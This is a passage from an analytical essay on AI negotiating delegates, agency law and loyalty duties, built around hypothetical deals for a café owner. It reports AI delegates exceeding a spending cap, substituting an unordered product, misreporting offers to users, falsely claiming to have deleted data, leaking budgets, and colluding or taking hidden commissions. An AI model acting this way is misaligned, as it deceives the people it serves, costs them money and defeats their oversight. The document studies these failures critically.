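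American agency law is similar. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent who wants the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement, and otherwise deal fairly with her. She can consent in advance to a specific transaction, or to a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Ana could therefore agree to commissions of up to 2% on kitchen equipment, but a blanket waiver of conflicts would not count as valid consent.

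A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The deal then has the effect it would have had if she had authorised it at the start. Suppose the engineer's delegate signs at $100 an hour, below her $110 floor, with guaranteed follow-on work, and then tells her. If she approves, the deal binds her, but under the Restatement she must accept all of it, so she cannot keep the guarantee and reject the rate. Her approval does not bind her if she did not realise that she was missing a material fact, such as that this client had honoured only three of its last five guarantees.

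Ratification is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the principal chooses late. If the delegate had apparent authority, the engineer may be bound by the contract whether or not she approves it, and her approval would then show little more than a decision not to object. The Restatement addresses a similar problem by providing that an agent cannot rely on a ratification that the principal gave only to avoid a loss. The client faces the opposite danger, because a principal who could wait indefinitely would ratify the deals that turned out well and disown the rest. The law therefore bars ratification once circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the other side to the deal.

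Imagined consent leaves out the chance to bargain that a principal would have had if asked. If the delegate's company had told Ana about the $100, she might have said yes, or she might have said, "Fine, but I want $80 of it." Evidence that she would have accepted the final deal rather than lose the machine does not show what she could have got if she had been free to refuse. In *Rukhadze*, too, the judge thought an equal split was likely, but that split would have come from a negotiation, and the men's conduct deprived their principals of the chance to negotiate.

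A fair objection is that a delegate whose principal is on a long flight has to guess what she would say. But that guess is about the terms of the deal. A company hardly ever needs to keep a commission for itself before its customer can be reached. It can accept the offer on her behalf, hold the commission for her, and ask her about it later.

### When the principals cannot be asked

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of thousands or millions, most of whom never speak to the lawyers. The lawyers can settle everyone's claims at once. Suppose a company sued by its customers is willing to pay $2 million to end the case. It does not care whether the customers get $1.5 million and their lawyers $500,000, or each group gets $1 million. The lawyers strongly prefer the second split, and the customers take no part in the negotiations. The lawyers and the company can therefore collude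 against the customers, who are the lawyers' principals, without anyone telling a lie.

Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with the problem by putting a judge in the place of the missing consent. A settlement can bind the class only if the judge finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". In deciding this, the judge must consider whether:

- the class representatives and lawyers represented the class adequately;
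- the two sides negotiated at arm's length;
- the relief is adequate, given the risks and delay of going to trial and the terms on which the lawyers get paid;
- the settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other.

The parties must also identify any side agreement connected with the settlement. Class members can object, and any payment to an objector for dropping the objection needs the court's approval.

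Half of this list is about conduct and half is about the deal, so the rule falls between fiduciary law and the informed-preference standard. The judge estimates what a sensible class member would accept, but has no share in the money and knows the fee arrangement. The rule's weakness is that both sides want the settlement approved by the time of the hearing, so the judge hears only arguments for it unless somebody objects.

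A similar review would make sense wherever one delegate bargains for many principals, such as 3,000 tenants negotiating with a single landlord. Asking each tenant about each term would be impractical, but an independent reviewer could at least check what the delegate's company stood to gain and whether some tenants got worse terms so that others could get better ones. Ana's delegate doesn't have this reason for not asking her, because she can answer a question in a minute.

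### Whether an AI delegate can be an agent in law

Under present law, Ana's delegate cannot itself owe her any of these duties. A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal, and software does not agree to anything. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program also has no assets to pay a court judgment.

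The obvious alternative is to hold the company responsible. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that the common law will do this by itself, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control what the agent does, and users have little control over the companies whose software they run. They conclude that legislation is necessary.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI system finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that deployed the system has an arrangement with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The usual aims of AI training, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, do not obviously rule it out, and Riedl and Desai want developers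 to add loyalty to them.

Riedl and Desai trace the problem to the order in which models prioritise instructions. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec they examined, from February 2025, puts the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. A company can therefore tell a shopping delegate to favour certain sellers, in a prompt that the shopper never sees. In another of their examples, no one is paid to favour a seller, but the delegate passes over the cheaper one because the more expensive one has promised to fight animal cruelty, a cause that the developer's training has taught the model to favour. They also count this as disloyal if it costs the user money.

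Riedl and Desai use "disclosure" to mean telling the other side who the principal is, rather than telling the principal about conflicts. A seller needs to know who will pay, and under agency law an agent who hides the principal's existence can become personally liable on the contract. Without this disclosure, a restaurant whose table was booked by a reseller's bot has no customer to hold responsible when nobody turns up. In a negotiation between delegates, each side has an interest in knowing whom the other represents, even though neither should learn the other's reservation value.

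### Making the makers loyal

Genasci Smith and colleagues would have Congress make the developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, but only while a system is acting for a user with delegated authority, and only within that task. They would begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. The companies would have four obligations:

- to disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the system's decisions;
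- not to steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- to use the data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
- to obtain the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The third obligation could be the most valuable in bargaining. A company that runs thousands of delegates learns thousands of reservation values, and sellers would pay a lot for them. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare using such information to a lawyer's trading shares on a client's secrets, which is a breach whether or not the client is harmed. The second obligation is weaker, because somebody has to show that the steering did material harm.

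Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has the same weakness. He put it forward in June 2026, and in August it was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, providers of AI agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would prohibit behaviour that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". On a natural reading of those words, Ana would have to show that the $100 commission made her worse off, and so prove that the seller would have taken less than $4,600. Courts have refused to impose that inquiry on principals since *Keech*. A ban on undisclosed benefits, with no mention of detriment, would suit her much better.

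Private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce these duties, because the no-profit rule strips a fiduciary of his gains only when somebody discovers them. If a company takes $100 on each of 10,000 purchases and one customer in 20 finds out and recovers the money, the company repays $50,000 and keeps $950,000. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that this kind of steering is invisible by design and costs each user little. They want regulators to enforce the duties too, and companies to report incidents in which a system departs harmfully from its user's instructions.

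Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds a product on it all shape what it does. They argue that such a system cannot meet any of an agent's four main duties, which are loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. It cannot be loyal to the user alone when others have built their interests into it. It cannot disclose reliably because its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. One system they describe told a researcher that it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from one file but still held them in its working context. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for such systems, and they sometimes disobey clear orders or obey the wrong person.

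They also argue that liability does not discipline software that has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. When something goes wrong, it can be very hard to tell which of several companies caused it.

Some of this evidence will soon be out of date, as Cheong and colleagues admit. The argument about deterrence is sound for software but limited, because the companies behind it have plenty to lose. The difficulty of proving causation is a reason to prefer the no-profit rule to most of the alternatives. To recover the $100, Ana would only have to show that somebody took the money for acting as her negotiator, not which company's code made her delegate settle at $4,600. Of the four duties, loyalty in this narrow sense looks the easiest to enforce against a company.

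The loyalty test is harder to apply when nobody has taken a secret payment. Cheong and colleagues describe systems that end up serving a third party because they treat all the text in front of them as something to respond to. If the seller's delegate talks Ana's delegate into paying $4,900, there is no secret profit to hand over. The loyalty rules were designed to control temptation, but her delegate's failing was gullibility. Duties of care and obedience would have to cover such cases.

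The no-conflict rule is also relevant to a common arrangement that involves no commission, in which the same company supplies the delegates on both sides. A human agent can act for both parties to a transaction only with the informed consent of both, and it would be odd to hold the company to a lower standard. A company that charges for each completed deal would also have its own reason to want agreement.

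Cheong and colleagues suggest that, for now, companies should state plainly that their systems are not fiduciaries and owe users no duty of loyalty. This is honest, and better than letting the word "agent" mislead people. But under *Hopcraft* the terms of the contract help determine whether anyone has undertaken to be loyal, so in England a clear disclaimer could remove whatever protection the customer might have had. If every company uses the same disclaimer, Ana will know that she lacks a loyal negotiator, but knowing this won't help her find one.

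### Norms of a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), give a more philosophical argument for looking past preferences. They object to treating human values as a ranking of outcomes that an AI system should maximise. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values resist comparison on a single scale, and that rational choice theory does not determine which preferences should count. They propose that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards.

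The duties of an agent are an existing example of such standards. A solicitor's role determines what the solicitor may do, whatever a particular client would prefer. Clients, opponents and courts rely on the role, even though it forbids some things that a client might welcome. Standards of this kind suit delegated bargaining well because each deal has two principals. Ana and the seller might each prefer their own delegate to lie about rival offers, but both could reasonably agree to a rule that neither delegate may lie.

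Someone still has to set the role norms, though, and the companies that build delegates are likely to have the most influence in any negotiation over them. The norms also depend on preferences. A good agent takes no secret commissions and tries to get what the principal wants, which again raises the question of whether to follow her instructions, her present wishes or her informed ones. Even if the engineer's delegate has no conflicts of interest, that does not settle whether it should accept $100 an hour with a guarantee. Under loyalty and consent, it should tell her everything relevant and let her choose, but that procedure does not determine which contract to sign if she cannot answer in time.

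## Five suspicious deals under each standard

Suppose Ana asks her delegate to buy a new machine of a named model for no more than $5,000. It comes back with one of five deals, each of which could make her wonder whose interests it was serving. The table compares each deal with the $4,600 a diligent delegate would have paid. The "provider" is the company that runs her delegate.

| | Price | Ana's surplus, current preferences | Ana's surplus, informed preferences | Seller's surplus |
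|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: machine alone | $4,600 | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| A. Machine with three-year service contract | $5,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $550 |
| B. Machine, after the delegates stopped haggling | $4,990 | $610 | $110 | $590 |
| C. Refurbished machine of another model | $4,600 | $400 | $1,100 | $600 |
| D. Machine, with $200 left to a struggling seller | $4,800 | $800 | $300 | $400 |
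| E. Machine, with a secret $100 to the provider | $4,600 | $1,000 | $500 | $100 |

The refurbished machine is worth $5,000 to Ana now and would be worth $5,700 if she knew how often each model breaks down. The table assumes it cost the seller $4,000.

The seller beats his benchmark surplus in four of the five deals, but that does not show that Ana lost. Liang and Xu compare delegates' contracts with those that game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers, to distinguish delegates that create value from those that transfer it to the other side or destroy it. On Ana's current preferences, A creates $600 of value. B and D create none and move money from Ana to the seller, while E moves $100 from the seller to the provider. But Liang and Xu fix each side's payoffs in advance, and the result for C depends on which of Ana's preferences set her payoffs. C, the refurbished machine, lowers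 the combined surplus from $1,200 to $1,000 on her current preferences and raises it from $700 to $1,700 on her informed ones.

### Why friendly messages prove little

The delegates' messages would be warm in most of these deals, and a suspicious observer would probably start with them. But principals can have good reasons to want a cooperative representative, as Gilson and Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), a study of lawyers in litigation.

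In their simplest example, two people dispute how to divide $100. Each can hand over all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part, which forces the other to spend $15 to uncover some of it. If both are open, each gets $50. If both hide things, each gets $35. If only one does, that one gets $70 and the other gets $15. Hiding pays better whatever the other person does, so both do it and get $35 each instead of $50.

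Lawyers can help opposing clients cooperate. Suppose both sides must name their lawyers before the case begins, and a client who has picked a cooperative lawyer can switch without penalty if the other side has picked an aggressive one. After that, neither side can change lawyers. Choosing a cooperative lawyer then carries no risk, and that lawyer could lose a valuable reputation by turning aggressive during the case.

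Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea on Harvard law students playing for money. Only 7 of 40 chose the cooperative representative when they had to stick with their choice, compared with 35 of 46 when they could switch. The experiment shows that people will choose cooperation when it is safe, but it can't show that a real lawyer would keep cooperating, because the representatives were fixed lists of moves.

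Gilson and Mnookin found that divorce lawyers in Northern California with a reputation for solving problems apparently exchanged documents informally and rarely insisted on formal questioning. A client who saw only that might think her lawyer was going easy on her husband. The evidence comes from a small number of interviews, and they call it only suggestive.

They also describe collusion that looks like a fight. Two lawyers who charge by the hour can both gain by contesting everything, at the expense of both clients. A provider that charged by the message would have a similar reason to let its delegates haggle for days.

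Cooperation can still work against a particular client. A lawyer has a reputation to protect across many cases, but an aggressive move may be lawful and help the present client. One lawyer facing this conflict warned his opponent by saying "en garde", which saved his reputation but may have breached his duty to keep his client's strategy confidential. The conflict could be sharper for AI delegates, because one model may bargain for thousands of principals and meet the same sellers every day. Gilson and Mnookin propose that the client agree to a cooperative strategy at the start and let the lawyer withdraw if she later changes her mind.

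Suspicion of friendliness can also do harm. *When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019) followed 21,757 lawyers through 4,913 intellectual property lawsuits and found that they were less cooperative in court when they faced someone they used to work with, which the paper attributes to a need to prove their loyalty. These cases were longer and more contentious, and stock market returns suggest that the clients lost value. With AI negotiators, warmth may well be a good tactic. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a large competition between them, identifies warmth as crucial to success. Dominance won better terms, but it didn't make agreement more likely or create more value.

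### Deal A: a service contract and a broken cap

Ana's delegate spent $250 more than she allowed and bought a service contract she had not asked for. She is better off by $250 on her current preferences and by $750 on her informed ones. The messages would show the delegates working out what each side needed. Ana's delegate might mention that a breakdown on a Saturday costs the café a day's trade, and the seller's delegate might reply that the seller can do repairs cheaply. An auditor with only the mandate and the contract would see that Ana's delegate had exceeded the cap and that the seller's surplus had nearly tripled.

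A better reason for suspicion is that the delegates could have added the service contract without breaking the cap, since the seller does better than the benchmark at any package price above $4,900. At $5,000, Ana would have had a surplus of $1,500 and the seller $300. Going over the cap gave the seller a larger share of the joint gain without increasing it. A faithful delegate would have pushed for $5,000 first, and the messages would show whether this one did.

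The deal fails the instruction standard. It would still fail if the seller billed $4,600 for the machine and $650 for the service contract, because Ana's mandate covered only the machine. The deal meets the current-preference standard if her delegate had good reason to think she would want the contract, perhaps because she had talked about breakdowns. It comfortably meets the informed-preference standard, since Ana would still be $350 ahead of the benchmark even if slow repairs made the contract worth $400 less to her. The deal does not break the loyalty rules, because nobody on Ana's side had a conflicting interest, but exceeding a limit breaches the separate duty to obey.

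Asking Ana would have settled the matter. The package is worth $6,500 to her whether or not she knows the breakdown rate, so she could have given a sound answer immediately. In Liu's simulated negotiations, asking the principal uses one of the delegate's ten turns, and a yes gives the delegate the authority it lacked. A delegate that could have reached Ana has little excuse for not asking, even though she would have agreed.

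### Deal B: the haggling stops at $4,990

This deal would leave the shortest log. The seller's delegate asks how flexible the buyer is on price, Ana's delegate says she can go to $5,000, and they settle on $4,990 and thank each other. An observer would suspect collusion because two delegates are unlikely to settle $10 below a secret cap by accident.

But the leak may just be carelessness. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that a candid answer about price flexibility can help the seller and weaken the buyer's position. It describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget. The models Liu tested revealed their principal's reservation value in anywhere from 2% to 80% of negotiations. A tacit agreement to stop haggling could produce the same messages as a careless answer, and either would cost Ana $390.

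The result even looks fair, since Ana gets $610 and the seller $590. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small language models to bargain, scores a buyer's delegate by the share it wins of the range between the two sides' reservation prices. By that measure, Ana's delegate won 51%, while a diligent one would have won 83%.

Principals may not notice when a weaker delegate gets them a worse deal. In Anthropic's trial market, a seller's delegate asked $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's delegate offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the market, participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings.

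Deal B passes the instruction standard, because Ana said "no more than $5,000" and her delegate paid less. Liu's main score would pass it too if the delegate had kept the cap to itself, since any agreement within the limit counts and surplus appears separately. Measured from her cap to the best price available, the delegate won

($5,000 − $4,990) / ($5,000 − $4,600) = 2.5%

of what it could have saved her. The deal clearly fails the current-preference standard, because buyers don't set a cap in the hope of paying it. It fails the informed-preference standard as well, leaving her $110 instead of $500. The loyalty rules apply only if somebody gained from the early finish, for example because the provider earns an undisclosed fee for each completed deal. Otherwise, this is a failure of diligence.

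Asking Ana "Will you take $4,990?" would have made things worse. She needed to know that her delegate had stopped trying, and the question would not have told her. She would have expected a surplus of $610 and said yes, and the delegate could then have claimed her consent.

Pan and colleagues found that involving a simulated user raised payouts by 13.7% on average, and by 35.8% in a simple buying and selling game. About half of the average gain came from a conversation before bargaining began. A user who only sent replies like "I'll leave it to you" made no difference. Consulting the principal is less useful when the delegate's account is inaccurate, and delegates misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. In one case, a delegate reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48.

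### Deal C: a refurbished machine of another model

The messages would read like a technical discussion of failure rates, the price of spare parts and what the workshop had replaced. Ana would then open the box and find a second-hand machine of a model she didn't order. An observer would suspect that the seller wanted to clear old stock and had supplied the impressive figures himself. That worry is serious, because in the financial-advice scenarios in *Loyal Agents*, fabricated endorsements and urgency cues led GPT-5.5 to change its recommendations.

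The deal breaks Ana's instruction twice, since the machine is neither new nor the named model. Judged by her current preferences, it leaves her $400 instead of $1,000. Judged by the preferences she would have if she knew the breakdown rates, it leaves her $1,100 instead of $500, so the informed standard is the only preference standard it passes. It breaks the loyalty rules only if somebody paid for the switch.

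The delegate, however, has only an estimate of what an informed Ana would want. Let *p* be the probability that the estimate is right, and suppose that her current valuations hold otherwise. Switching machines gains her $600 if the estimate is right and loses her $600 if it is wrong, so her expected gain is

$600*p* − $600(1 − *p*) = $1,200*p* − $600

which is positive only if *p* is above one half.

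That is a low bar for overriding an explicit choice. A delegate that was 60% sure could claim an expected gain of $120, based on a probability that only it had estimated. The threshold for *p* would fall to 20% if Ana could return the refurbished machine for a $150 fee and still buy the one she wanted at $4,600, because a wrong estimate would then cost her only $150.

Asking her is much better than either gamble. If her answer reveals whether the estimate is right, she gains $600 when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong. With a 60% chance that it is right, asking is worth $360 on average, three times as much as switching without asking.

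But the question has to include the breakdown rates and their source. Without the rates, Ana would compare a surplus of $400 with one of $1,000 and refuse. Asking her also wouldn't correct a false figure from the seller, so the delegate would need to check the rates first.

### Deal D: $200 of kindness

Here the seller's delegate says that his shop may close, and Ana's delegate replies that it will not press him below $4,800. An observer would see that Ana's delegate knew it could get a better price and chose not to. Ana paid the seller $200 more than she had to.

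The deal follows her instructions. It leaves her $200 short of the benchmark on both measures, so it meets the other two preference standards if she would value helping him at $200 or more, and fails them otherwise.

Some principals would happily give up money to be kind to a counterparty. One participant in Anthropic's market, whose counterparties were his co-workers, told Claude that it was important to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler" and that he wanted to help people explore their hobbies. A delegate that conceded $200 to a struggling colleague might have understood him well, but Ana expressed no such wish. The delegate's own sympathy is no evidence of what its principal wants, as with DeMott's agent who admires a charitable buyer.

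The hardship may not be real, either. In the same market, a delegate begged for a bike that would "turn everything around" for a poor, tired cowboy, because its principal had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. That was a joke among colleagues, but a delegate that gives $200 to anyone with a sad story will soon attract many more such requests. Under the informed-preference standard, the evaluator would have to find out whether the shop was in trouble and whether Ana would still want to help.

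The deal probably breaks the loyalty rules unless Ana consented. Nobody took a secret payment, but the delegate deliberately spent her money to benefit someone else. The rules are therefore harsher on kindness than on the lazy bargaining in deal B, which cost Ana nearly twice as much. That difference is defensible because a careless delegate is still working for its principal, while this one had begun to work partly for the seller.

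The delegate could easily resolve this case by asking Ana, "He says he may lose his shop. Would you like to leave him the last $200?" She needs no technical knowledge to answer. She could also follow Gilson and Mnookin's advice and agree to a cooperative approach beforehand, with a line in her mandate that lets the delegate concede up to $200 to small local sellers.

### Deal E: a secret $100

Of the five deals, this one would have the best-looking messages. Ana's delegate gathers competing prices, makes a low opening offer and concedes slowly until the two sides reach $4,600. Nothing in the deal or the log would make an observer suspect collusion. Suspicion would arise only if somebody found the payment in the provider's accounts or noticed that the provider's delegates keep choosing this seller.

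*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among AI agents, examines messages and actions together because either alone can give a different picture. This makes sense for B and D, where the messages help explain the price. It would not be enough here, because the $100 passes between two companies, so the payment may never appear in the delegate's log and the delegate may not know about it.

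The deal passes all three preference standards, because the commission changes neither the machine nor its price. Even if full information includes the commission, knowing about it would not change what the machine is worth to Ana, and it would count against the price only if the seller would have accepted less. The commission violates the loyalty rules either way.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) suggests why the payment matters even if Ana paid no more because of it. It models principals who describe their preferences to a proxy, which then acts for them on a platform. In this model, telling the proxy the truth is a principal's best policy exactly when the proxy serves her rather than the platform. If Ana learns that sellers pay her provider, she has a reason to hide her true preferences next time, perhaps by claiming that her cap is $4,700. She would then lose the machine whenever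 a seller held out for $4,800, a price that would have given her a surplus of $800.

A benefit to the delegate's side is not always wrong. Another participant in Anthropic's market told Claude that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. Claude chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3 and openly told the seller's delegate why it wanted them. A $100 gift would have been just as acceptable if the participant had offered it, but Ana never had the chance to offer or refuse.

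The provider needed to tell Ana that the seller was paying it a $100 commission and ask whether she agreed. Asking only "Shall I buy at $4,600?" would not have been enough, because she would have said yes without knowing about the commission.

### The verdicts

No single standard rules out all three of deals B, C and E. Deal B passes under obedience because a price cap does not require a delegate to seek a better deal. Deal C passes under idealisation because that standard replaces the choice Ana made with one she might have made. Deal E fails only under a rule about conduct, because a loyal delegate could have agreed the same terms.

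| | Instruction standard | Current-preference standard | Informed-preference standard | Loyalty rules | Would one question have settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service contract, over the cap | Fails | Passes, if the delegate had good reason to think she wanted the contract | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| B. Haggling stops at $4,990 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless somebody gained from the early finish | Only if it admitted that the haggling had stopped |
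| C. Refurbished machine | Fails | Fails | Passes, if the estimate is right | Passes, unless somebody paid for the switch | Only if it included reliable breakdown rates |
| D. $200 of kindness | Passes | Fails, unless the kindness is worth $200 to her | Fails, unless it would be worth $200 to her if informed | Probably fails without her consent | Yes |
| E. Secret $100 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Only if it disclosed the payment |

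## How well a delegate can know what its principal wants

Deal C, the refurbished machine, was a good deal only if the delegate correctly guessed what Ana would want once she knew the breakdown rates. Deal D, the $200 kindness, depended on whether she would want to help the seller. Judging either deal by her preferences assumes that someone can find out what they are. Experiments with AI delegates, and older studies of people who choose for others, give some idea of how often delegates get such preferences right.

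### Ten books and a five-minute chat

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. A Claude delegate then pitched and haggled for each of them on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the delegate's own. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

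Ten books form 45 pairs, so the delegates put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for a guess. Another way to read the figure is to imagine a delegate that knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Its score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

which comes to 61% when *k* is 22%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is. But a delegate with that much knowledge would pick the wrong one of two books almost four times in ten.

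The delegates traded well given the information they had. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the delegates had too little information about the participants, so a longer interview would probably have helped more than tougher bargaining.

The current-preference standard judges a deal only by what the delegate reasonably understood its principal to want. After a five-minute chat, a delegate can reasonably be wrong about many of its principal's choices, and the deals it makes on that basis would still pass. Anyone applying the standard therefore has to check whether the delegate learned enough for the deal in question, as well as whether it drew sensible conclusions from what it learned.

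### The second snowboard

Project Deal, Anthropic's earlier experiment, shows how people rate deals that a delegate has made for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegates to behave. Each delegate had $100 to spend and could not consult its principal once trading began. In the run that counted, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then handed over the goods.

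Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of the four runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, Opus delegates sold for $2.68 more on average than Haiku delegates and bought for $2.45 less. The mean price in the market was about $20.

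The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the bundle Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

People may still be able to tell when a delegate has served them badly. Each end of the fairness scale meant unfairness to a different party, so opposite complaints could have cancelled out. Satisfaction ratings don't have that problem, but Opus led by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which is also within the range of chance. A couple of dollars may not have mattered much to people clearing out their closets. Still, the participants saw the results of all four runs when they ranked the bundles. Ana sees one price and has nothing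 to compare it with, so her satisfaction would be even weaker evidence that a deal suited her.

She also could not work out her loss from how capable her delegate is. Liang and Xu found that when two models came from the same company, the stronger one took the larger share of the surplus, but that this did not hold between companies. The flagship version of Alibaba's Qwen, a highly capable model, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to flagship models from other companies.

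The delegate that bought its principal a duplicate snowboard matched his taste very well, since he had presumably chosen the same board himself, but it lacked the information that he already owned one. A short interview about interests mostly reveals how much someone likes a thing, not how much another one would be worth to him. Project Swap's ranking test could miss the same kind of mistake, because a delegate could rank all ten books correctly and still come back with a novel that its principal finished last month.

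The snowboarder was already well informed, since he knew what he owned. Asking him "Do you already have one?" would have prevented the mistake, but telling him more about snowboards would not have. The purchase therefore counts against letting a delegate act on preferences it has inferred, whether current or informed. Following his instructions would not have prevented the mistake either, unless he had forbidden duplicates.

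### Principals who explain themselves well, and those who don't

Some people are better than others at telling a delegate what they want. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for delegates that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much with delegates as when people bargained for themselves, contrary to one prediction that delegates would make outcomes more alike. When the same delegates faced different counterparties, the results varied with who had written the instructions. The writer mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more.

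The delegates did not know their principals' gender or personality, yet both helped to explain the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. These reversals suggest that the delegates were not faithfully passing on what their principals wanted, because a stable preference should push the price the same way whoever does the bargaining. Some of the variation probably comes from how people write. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an AI system in line with one's aims "machine fluency", and found that it varied significantly between people.

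Under the instruction standard, two engineers with the same fear of gaps between jobs could write different mandates and get very different contracts, and neither would have grounds for complaint. The current-preference standard does better on this problem, as long as the delegate asks about what the mandate leaves out.

Project Deal's results seem to conflict with those of Imas, Lee and Misra, as Anthropic acknowledges. Participants who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less for what they bought. Their own items sold for roughly $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. The results may differ because Anthropic built its delegates' prompts from interviews, which could have reduced differences that remain when people write the prompts themselves. If so, a good interview would help the less fluent principals most.

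An accurate description of one's preferences is not always the best instruction. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the prompts stated how much each side would lose from delay. Among the factors the experiment varied, these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can choose its setting freely, whatever it would really lose from delay, and do better by choosing well. A delegate that tried to infer its principal's real patience from a prompt written this way would get it wrong, as the principal intended.

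### Relatives predicting patients' choices

When a patient cannot communicate, doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Like a delegate whose principal is on a long flight, the surrogate cannot check the answer, but has often known the patient for decades. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

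Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no better than next of kin did. Discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not help in the studies reviewed, though the wider evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after a discussion; in one of them, the surrogates had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher. It also reports agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. *I Wish I Knew* describes a more worrying pattern, in which such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. A long intake interview could likewise make a delegate readier to act without making it more likely to be right.

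Even these rates can overstate how well surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about hypothetical strokes, and the pairs agreed on 76.5% of answers overall. In the first scenario, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a doctor who assumed that everybody did would have been right more often. In the second, surrogates were right for 87% of patients, while a doctor who assumed that nobody would choose a clot-removal procedure over the drug would have been right for 90.5%. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was never above 0.18.

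Shalowitz and colleagues deliberately used a similar assumption. Their rule was that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios the rule covered, which were easier than most, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

This is encouraging for AI delegates, since their developers can collect plenty of data on what buyers in general want. It is less encouraging for people with unusual tastes, because a delegate that relies on what most café owners want will be least accurate where Ana differs from them. It also suggests comparing Project Swap with a tougher baseline than a coin toss, since ranking the ten books by general popularity might have matched people's own rankings on more than 50% of pairs without any chat.

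Many surrogates do not try to predict patients' preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% focused more on the patient's well-being. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using algorithms to predict what patients want. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. That may be a loving way to treat a parent, but a delegate that bargained this way would be following what Gabriel calls interests instead of either preference standard.

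### Predicting a limit

A delegate also needs to know how far it may go without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes. She would like the discounted wide-toe sneakers her delegate finds, but she may still want to be asked before it buys them, for instance if she could not return them or if reviewers disagreed about the fit.

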